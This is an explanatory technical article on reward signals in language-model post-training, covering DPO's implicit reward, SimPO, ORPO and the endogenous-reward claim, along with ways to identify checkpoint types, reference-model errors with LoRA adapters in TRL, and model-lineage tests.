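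Razin and colleagues leave open why the chat-trained implicit models were ten points better on mathematics and code. They also found a gap of over ten points on held-out chat pairs, where Lin and colleagues had found almost none. This discrepancy is unexplained too, but the two teams used different models and settings, so the size of the gap probably depends on details of the training. Neither team tested a model with more than 8 billion parameters.

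*LaSeR* (2025) reports another problem, specific to long reasoning. The implicit reward rose with length in all 32 solutions the paper scored, which a 7-billion-parameter Open-Reasoner-Zero model had written for one competition problem. The reference was the Qwen base model. This rise is expected when a policy scores its own replies, because the average log-ratio at each token is a KL divergence, which can't be negative. At an average of 0.05 per token, the log-ratio is about 50 for a reply of 1,000 tokens and about 200 for one of 4,000. Since incorrect solutions tend to be longer, *LaSeR* concludes that the implicit reward is unreliable for comparing solutions.

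The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes two responses to such problems. DICE keeps the implicit reward but adds a penalty for length. Q-RM goes back to using separate models for grading and writing, and trains the grading model on preference data to score each token.

### Rewards without a reference model

SimPO, which Meng, Xia and Chen introduced in 2024, uses what its subtitle calls "a reference-free reward". For a reply of T tokens, this reward is

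r(x, y) = (β / T) log π_θ(y | x)

SimPO's reward is −β times the per-token cross-entropy loss used in SFT, computed on the same reply. It measures how probable the reply is under the current policy, with no comparison to an earlier model, so it is always negative and isn't zero at the start of training. SimPO's loss also subtracts a required margin γ from the difference in rewards.

Suppose the better reply has 100 tokens and a log-probability of −80, and the worse one has 50 tokens and a log-probability of −60. The worse reply ranks higher by total log-probability, but dividing by length gives −0.8 for the better reply and −1.2 for the worse, which reverses the ranking. With β = 2 and γ = 1, the rewards are −1.6 and −2.4, and the loss is −log σ(0.8 − 1), or 0.80. The loss is still above log 2, even though the ranking is right, because the gap of 0.8 between the rewards is smaller than the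 margin γ.

ORPO, another method from 2024, combines preference training with SFT in one stage. It converts each reply's average log-probability into a typical token probability p, and uses the log-odds, log( p / (1 − p) ), in place of DPO's implicit reward. In the example, p is 0.45 for the better reply and 0.30 for the worse, so the log-odds are −0.20 and −0.84 and the preference loss is 0.42. ORPO multiplies this loss by a weight and adds it to the ordinary SFT loss on the better reply. Unlike the DPO and SimPO losses, the SFT term directly opposes a fall in the better reply's probability.

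In both methods, the "reward" is a rescaled probability of the reply under the policy itself. Removing the reference model doesn't fix the weakness with new wording. Razin and colleagues also tested implicit reward models without a reference model, and found that the reference model didn't explain why implicit reward models do worse than explicit ones on new wording.

### Does every language model contain a reward model?

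If a reply's log-probability can serve as a reward, a language model may be able to provide one without being trained on preference data. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) claim in *Generalist Reward Models* that any language model trained on next-token prediction already contains a powerful general reward model, which they call the endogenous reward.

Their argument uses inverse reinforcement learning, which starts from an expert's behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain it. One version of this problem looks for a Q-function, which gives the total future reward to expect after each possible next token. Li and colleagues show that its objective is the same as next-token prediction with Q-values in place of logits. They therefore treat the logits as Q-values and calculate each token's reward as

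r_t = α log π(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_{t−1}) + V_t − V_{t+1}

where V is the value of the text so far, calculated from the logits, and α is a constant. When these rewards are added up over a reply, each V after the first cancels, which leaves

r(x, y) = α log π(y | x) + V(x)

V(x) is the same for every reply to a prompt, so comparing replies by endogenous reward means comparing their log-probabilities under the model, without dividing by length as SimPO does.

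The rewards for individual tokens are less certain. *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) had already pointed out that adding a constant to all the logits at one position leaves the probabilities unchanged. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give the same probabilities as 7, 6 and 5, but V is 2.41 in the first case and 7.41 in the second. Next-token training doesn't determine which is right. *LC-ERD* (2026) nonetheless treats the claim as a mathematical equivalence and uses it as the basis of a method for training reasoning models.

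The interpretation also depends on a proof that treats the training text as near-optimal demonstrations by an expert, as the 2026 survey on reward modelling notes. That assumption is plausible for carefully chosen SFT replies but not for web text. As a counterexample, Rafailov and colleagues write in their introduction that a model should know about a misconception that half of people believe, but shouldn't repeat it half the time. A reward based on log-probability would favour the misconception as much as the truth.

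Li and colleagues tested the endogenous reward of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on RM-Bench, a benchmark for reward models. The scores are percentages of pairs ranked correctly.

| Reward | Chat | Mathematics | Code | Safety | Reported average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endogenous reward | 84.7 | 56.7 | 53.2 | 91.2 | 70.2 |
| Skywork reward model (8B) | 69.5 | 60.6 | 54.5 | 95.7 | 70.1 |
| Same Qwen model as a judge, comparing pairs | 55.1 | 50.8 | 50.6 | 80.4 | 61.4 |

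The result is impressive for a method with no extra training, but the lead over Skywork's model comes entirely from chat. The Qwen model was also an assistant that had already been through post-training, so the test can't show that pre-training alone produces a good reward. (The comparison includes Tülu 2 DPO 13B, which scored 63.8. Li and colleagues list it among the "explicitly trained" reward models, although it is a DPO policy.)

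They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by reinforcement learning on its own endogenous reward, and its average on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 33.0 to 38.8. The formula for the optimal policy suggests that this training makes the model give its most likely reply more consistently, which helps when that reply is usually right. If the reward is α log π and the reference is the starting model, the optimal probability of a reply is proportional to its starting probability raised to the power 1 + α/β. With their β of 0.01, and assuming α = 1, the power is 101, so two replies with starting probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 would end at about 0.98 and 0.02. Always choosing the most likely next token from the starting model might have a similar effect without any training, but in their results table they compare the trained model only with ordinary sampling.

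Li and colleagues also prove that such training improves the upper bound on how far the policy falls short of the expert. The bound grows with the square of the reply's length before this training, and in proportion to the length after it. A better bound doesn't guarantee a better policy. They also show that a second round using the new model's own reward would change nothing, and warn that the method could amplify biases in the starting model.

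Other researchers look for the reward in the hidden vectors instead. Liang, Li and colleagues, in *Your Reasoning Model is Secretly a Reward Model*, use the model's hidden vectors to judge whether an answer is correct, and argue that confidence based on token probabilities is often miscalibrated. *Latent Thinking Optimization* (2025) reports that classifiers trained on the hidden vectors of ordinary language models such as Llama and Mistral did well at separating good reasoning from bad. This is evidence that a language model has information about the quality of a reply before any preference training. But extracting it took a trained classifier, which does much the same job as the row of weights w in an ordinary reward model.

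## How can one tell which kind of model a checkpoint is?

A checkpoint's files reliably show what the network outputs. A reader usually needs the model card or the training logs to find out which stage of training produced the checkpoint. Only the training code and the developers' account show its role in a training run.

### Configuration and weight files

Most open checkpoints come with a `config.json` file, which names the network's class. A name ending in `ForCausalLM` means the model has a head that outputs token probabilities, and one ending in `ForSequenceClassification` means it has a scoring head. The same file gives the number of outputs. A reward model normally has one, while several outputs suggest a classifier or a reward model that scores separate qualities.

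The weight files provide a check on the configuration. In Llama 3.1 8B, the token head is a matrix of 128,256 rows by 4,096 columns, and a reward model built from it has a single row instead. (Some small models reuse their input embeddings as the token head, so their files contain no separate matrix for it.)

A policy and its value model can share one file. The PPO trainer in early versions of TRL, Hugging Face's post-training library, used a class with both a token head and a value head. In the forum thread *PPOTrainer + LoRA and Continued Training*, a user's code identifies the value head's weights by the prefix `v_head.` in their names. A value model saved by itself can look exactly like a reward model, because both have one output.

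A checkpoint can also have a scoring head that was never trained. The software can attach a new head with random weights to any language model and save the result. Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer* includes a test command that uses a "dummy reward model" to check that the program runs. A quick way to detect an untrained head is to score a few dozen pairs of replies in which one is clearly better, because random weights should rank only about half of the pairs correctly.

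A token head is even weaker evidence, because base models, SFT models, DPO policies, judges and many process reward models all have one. A chat template among the tokenizer's files suggests post-training but doesn't prove it, since Qwen2.5's base models also have one and adding a template doesn't change the model's weights.

An adapter has its own configuration file, which names its base model and the kind of output it produces. According to Hugging Face's *PEFT Integration*, an adapter takes up a few megabytes, compared with several gigabytes for a full model. It can't run without the base model's weights, and combining it with different weights produces a different model.

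### Names and model cards

The Allen Institute for AI released a checkpoint from each stage of Tülu 3, which makes it a good family to practise on. These are the repository names for the 8-billion-parameter version:

| Repository name | What it is | Starting weights | Head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Base model, from Meta | Random | Tokens |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-SFT | SFT model | Base model | Tokens |
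| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-DPO | Policy after DPO | SFT model | Tokens |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B | Final model, after reinforcement learning | DPO model | Tokens |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RM | Reward model | SFT model | One score |

The configuration distinguishes the reward model from the other four checkpoints. It also distinguishes Meta's base model from the three Tülu language models, because the Allen Institute added a padding token and the vocabulary size in the configuration went from 128,256 to 128,264. The SFT, DPO and final checkpoints have the same architecture and matrix sizes, so readers have to tell them apart by their names and model cards.

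Checkpoint names follow no common standard. The final Tülu 3 model has no suffix, but in many families the name without a suffix belongs to the base model. Alibaba changed its convention between generations. Qwen2.5-7B is a base model and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is its assistant, but Qwen3-8B is an assistant and Qwen3-8B-Base is its base model. The first example in Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* runs DPO on Qwen3-0.6B, which someone used to the older names could easily mistake for a base model.

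A checkpoint's files don't show whether it served as a reference model. Tülu 3's SFT model was both the starting policy and the reference for DPO, but its files would be identical if the team had used a different reference.

An author can include this information in a model card. *dpo implicit reward*, a model card for a small experiment with Qwen2.5-0.5B, lists four directories. One holds an SFT adapter, and another holds the full model with that adapter merged in, which the card labels π_ref. The third holds a DPO adapter (β = 0.1, 8,000 preference pairs), and the fourth holds a reward model trained on 8,000 pairs, stored as an adapter plus a scoring head. The last two both use the merged SFT model as their base. This is consistent with the π_ref label but doesn't prove it, because the author could have measured the DPO ratios against another model.

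### The reference in training code

DPO code is easy to recognise because the loss needs four log-probabilities for each pair. RLHF Book's *Lecture 6* names them `policy_chosen_logps`, `policy_rejected_logps`, `reference_chosen_logps` and `reference_rejected_logps`. The reference model is the one the code uses to compute the last two.

In TRL, developers can pass a reference model to the DPO trainer. If they don't, the reference is the policy as it was before DPO began, according to Hugging Face. A script that starts DPO from a base model and names no reference therefore uses that base model as the reference, not an SFT model.

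Two other settings can mislead a reader who is looking for a second, frozen model. With `precompute_ref_log_probs`, the trainer computes the reference's log-probabilities in advance, as Tülu 3 did. With `sync_ref_model`, the trainer periodically updates the reference, by default replacing it every 512 steps with a blend of 60 percent current policy and 40 percent old reference.

The value of β matters as much as the reference argument. TRL's GRPO trainer keeps the model close to the reference policy only if the user changes the default β of 0, although the introduction to Hugging Face's page on the trainer describes this as part of the method. In DPO, setting β to exactly 0 would give every pair a loss of 0.693 whatever the policy did, so the policy would learn nothing.

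Documentation can get the model types wrong too. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* for version 0.7.10, an early release, correctly says that DPO expects a language model with a token head, but its parameter list recommends `AutoModelForSequenceClassification`, the class for reward models. A model of that class doesn't output token probabilities, so DPO can't compute the log-ratios it needs for training.

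### How adapters let one model fill two roles

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the most common kind of adapter, freezes each weight matrix W that it modifies and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + (a / r) · B · A

Here r is the rank, which sets how thin A and B are, and a is a scaling constant. If W is 4,096 by 4,096 and r is 16, W has 16.8 million weights, while A and B together have 131,072, or 0.8 percent as many. B normally starts at zero, so a new adapter changes nothing until training begins.

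The network is the policy when the adapter is on, and turning the adapter off restores the original model, which can serve as the reference. The trainer therefore needs only one copy of the large matrices. PyTorch's *disable_adapter* documents a function for this and gives DPO as its example. Hugging Face's guide to adapters describes an experimental version of PPO in which a single base model with several adapters provides the policy's probabilities, the reference's probabilities and the rewards.

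A popular course's notebook on DPO with Mistral 7B loaded a separate reference model. The GitHub user alvarobartt wrote that the notebook didn't need one with LoRA, because the trainer would use the model without its adapter as the reference. That advice is right when the weights under a new adapter are those of the SFT model.

Switching off the adapter to get the reference model fails if the SFT stage also used an adapter and nobody merged it into the base model. Suppose a developer trains an SFT adapter on a base model, then continues training the same adapter with DPO. Switching it off removes the SFT along with the DPO, so the reference becomes the base model instead of the SFT model.

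| Model in memory | Policy | How the trainer gets the reference | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model with a new adapter | Adapter on | Adapter off | SFT model |
| Base model with the SFT adapter, now in DPO | Adapter on | Adapter off | Base model |
| Base model with two copies of the SFT adapter | First copy on | Second, frozen copy on | SFT model |

Using the base model instead of the SFT model as DPO's reference causes no error message. Suppose the base model gives the two replies in a pair log-probabilities of −100 (better) and −110 (worse), and SFT has raised these to −60 and −75. With the SFT model as the reference, both log-ratios start at 0 and the loss is 0.693. With the base model, they start at 40 and 35. At β = 0.1, the implicit rewards are then 4.0 and 3.5, and the loss is 0.474 before any DPO training. DPO's weight on the pair also falls from 0.5 to 0.38, because the loss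 counts SFT's widening of the gap between the replies as DPO's progress. During training, the constraint keeps the policy near the base model's probabilities instead of the SFT model's.

Hugging Face's page for version 0.7.10 described three ways to get the right reference model. Developers could load two complete models, which wastes memory. They could merge the SFT adapter into the base model and add a new adapter. Or they could load the SFT adapter twice under different names, train one copy and keep the other as the reference.

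If the developer trained the adapter with QLoRA, which rounds the base model's weights to 4 bits, the adapter has adjusted to the rounded weights. According to the page, merging it into the unrounded weights reduces performance by 1 to 2 percent and produces more empty replies. AgileRL's *Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)*, the documentation for another library, describes a separate frozen adapter as the default and switching the adapter off as an option.

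According to TRL's documentation as of August 2026, users can pass in a model with an existing adapter and continue training it, and the default reference is the model's state before DPO. For a base model with an SFT adapter, that state is the SFT model, so the trap should not arise. Yet *dpo implicit reward* says the reference must be the merged checkpoint, and warns against loading the base model with the SFT adapter and leaving the rest to TRL. That advice may reflect an older version of TRL. Since existing scripts often pin old versions, checking the first loss is safer than relying on either page.

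In the forum thread *Ref_model in DPOTrainer*, a user with an adapter on Mistral-7B-Instruct reports that making a separate reference copy froze the notebook, while leaving the reference out worked, and asks whether leaving it out affects the result. If the adapter was new, leaving the reference out has no effect, because Mistral-7B-Instruct is the right reference and the trainer can recover it by switching the adapter off. If the adapter had already been trained with SFT, the answer depends on the version of TRL.

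### Checks on a running job

The DPO loss at the first training step is a direct check on the reference model. If the policy and the reference match, the loss starts at 0.693 and the reward margin at 0. In the adapter example, a first loss of 0.474 would have shown that the reference was wrong.

Some departures from 0.693 are harmless. TRL logs an average over ten steps by default, so the first logged value already reflects some training. Logging every step shows the exact starting value. Hugging Face's *Training customization* suggests loading the reference in 8-bit precision to save memory, which shifts its probabilities slightly. Dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, would also make two identical models give different probabilities, but TRL turns it off in both by default. Other losses can start at different values. For example, the hinge loss in the same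 guide, max(0, 1 − β × the gap between the log-ratios), starts at 1.

The logged accuracy can look alarming at this point because it is 0 percent, not 50, when all the implicit rewards are exactly 0. TRL counts a pair as correct only if the better reply's implicit reward is higher than the worse reply's.

Passing the test shows only that the two models match. If the developer loads the base model by mistake and doesn't specify a reference model, both models are the base model and the loss is still 0.693.

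For reinforcement learning, the equivalent check is whether the KL divergence between the policy and the reference is 0 at the first update. TRL's GRPO trainer logs the KL only when β isn't 0, so a log without it comes from a run with no KL penalty. The user in the thread on continued PPO training found that the KL went back to 0 after resuming from a saved checkpoint, and asked how to verify that training was resuming properly. A KL of 0 means that the policy and the reference are identical. The adapter's weights may not have loaded, leaving the policy at its starting point, or the program may have copied the resumed policy into the reference. To find out which, the user could compare the policy's log-probabilities on a few fixed replies with those from before the interruption. If they match, the policy loaded correctly and the reference has changed.

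A frozen reference also has no gradients. The sample code in Hugging Face's customization guide runs the reference with gradient tracking switched off. A developer can confirm that the reference is frozen by checking that its weights are the same after a few steps. With `sync_ref_model` on, the weights will change at step 512, and the implicit rewards will jump towards 0 even though the policy hasn't got worse.

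Those implicit rewards appear in DPO logs as "rewards", though no reward model is involved. A reply in the forum thread *DPOConfig* explains that negative values mean only that the policy gives the responses lower probabilities than the reference model does, not that training has failed. If the better response has a reward of −0.2 and the worse one has −1.2, the margin is still a healthy 1.

The names of the metrics in a training log identify the kind of training. Hugging Face's trainers save this log with each intermediate checkpoint, in a file called `trainer_state.json`. If the developers upload this file, it is the best evidence of training stage a repository can contain.

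| Metric in a TRL log | What it shows |
|---|---|
| `loss` and `mean_token_accuracy`, with no rewards | SFT, or further pre-training with the same tool |
| `rewards/chosen`, `rewards/rejected`, `rewards/margins` | DPO; the rewards are log-ratios times β |
| `reward`, `frac_reward_zero_std` | GRPO; the reward comes from a verifier or reward model |
| `kl` in a GRPO log | β isn't 0, so the run has a reference model |
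| `clip_ratio/region_mean` | How often the ratio to the old policy went past the clipping limit |

### The case of text-davinci-002

When a model is available only through an API, outsiders have to judge which kind it is from its behaviour and what the developer publishes. Many people who did this in 2022 misjudged OpenAI's text-davinci-002.

In November 2022, a researcher writing under the name janus published a post about the model on LessWrong, a discussion forum. The model gave almost the same answer every time to questions with many reasonable answers, and it assigned that answer a very high probability. GPT-3's base model spread its probability much more widely. janus called the effect mode collapse and attributed it to RLHF in the post, which was originally titled *Mysteries of mode collapse due to RLHF*.

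Later that month, janus reported hearing from several credible sources that text-davinci-002 had not been through RLHF, and removed RLHF from the title. OpenAI's model index for researchers then described the training as supervised fine-tuning on human-written demonstrations and on model samples that labellers had rated 7 out of 7. The index listed reinforcement learning with a reward model for the next version, text-davinci-003. The original inference was still reasonable, because pre-training penalises a model for being more certain than its data justify, while reinforcement learning concentrates probability on replies with high rewards.

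Fine-tuning on top-rated samples is rejection sampling with people as the filter. It can push a model in the same direction as reinforcement learning, so narrow, repetitive output could come from either method. janus noted that models trained with RLHF also showed mode collapse, so the original observations held even though their explanation had to change.

People disagreed about whether OpenAI had misled readers. Its January 2022 announcement of InstructGPT described the RLHF procedure and introduced the InstructGPT models as the new default in its API, so a reader would naturally conclude that the API models had been trained that way. But OpenAI did disclose in a side note to the announcement that the API versions used "a similar but slightly different training method", which it planned to describe in a later publication. janus accepted part of the blame, having treated the lack of any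 correction as confirmation.

The side note was accurate, so the accusation of a false statement is wrong. But OpenAI used the name InstructGPT for models trained in different ways, and the note omitted that this one differed in being trained without reinforcement learning. That was the most important fact for researchers trying to explain the model's behaviour.

Other behavioural signs are no more reliable. For example, a checkpoint that follows instructions may still be a base model, because many base models are now trained on instruction data during mid-training.

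### Statistical tests of lineage

Researchers have had more success with a narrower question, whether one model descends from another. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed et al., 2025) tests whether two networks came from separate random starting weights. The test uses the fact that reordering a network's hidden units, along with the weights attached to them, doesn't change its output. If two networks have separate origins, their units are in unrelated orders, so shuffling the units of one shouldn't make the pair less similar. The chance that such a pair would be more similar than each of 99 shuffled versions is 1 in 100.

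Zhu and colleagues applied their tests to all 210 pairs of 21 open models and correctly identified every related pair. The tests still worked after extensive fine-tuning. The exact probabilities depend on assumptions about the architecture and training, so the researchers developed a second test, which doesn't give exact probabilities, for cases where someone has altered the network to hide its origin.

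Tests that use only a model's outputs have higher error rates. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) checks whether two models' outputs agree more often than those of unrelated models. On more than 600 models with up to 4 billion parameters, 90 to 95 percent of the models it flagged as derived from another model really were, and it found 80 to 90 percent of all derived models.

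The first of those figures depends on how common derived models are in the test. If half the models were derived and both figures were in the middle of their ranges, the method would wrongly flag about 7 percent of unrelated models. At that rate, in a collection where only 1 percent of models were derived, about eight in nine flags would be false.

Neither method identifies the training stage. Tülu 3's SFT, DPO and final checkpoints all descend from the same base model, so a perfect lineage test would show that they are all related.

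The weights may also contain some evidence of stage. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues reported in 2025 that reinforcement learning, in which they include DPO, changed only 5 to 30 percent of a model's weights and left the rest effectively unchanged. A reader with the checkpoints from before and after training could subtract one from the other and count the changed weights. But the count may depend more on the size of the updates than on the loss. In its guide to adapters, Hugging Face recommends a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ for full SFT, 20 times its rate for GRPO and 40 times its rate for DPO. Checkpoints usually store weights in 16-bit precision, which rounds away very small changes. SFT at a very low learning rate might therefore leave just as many weights unchanged, so a high count of unchanged weights is at most a hint that the checkpoint came from reinforcement learning or DPO.
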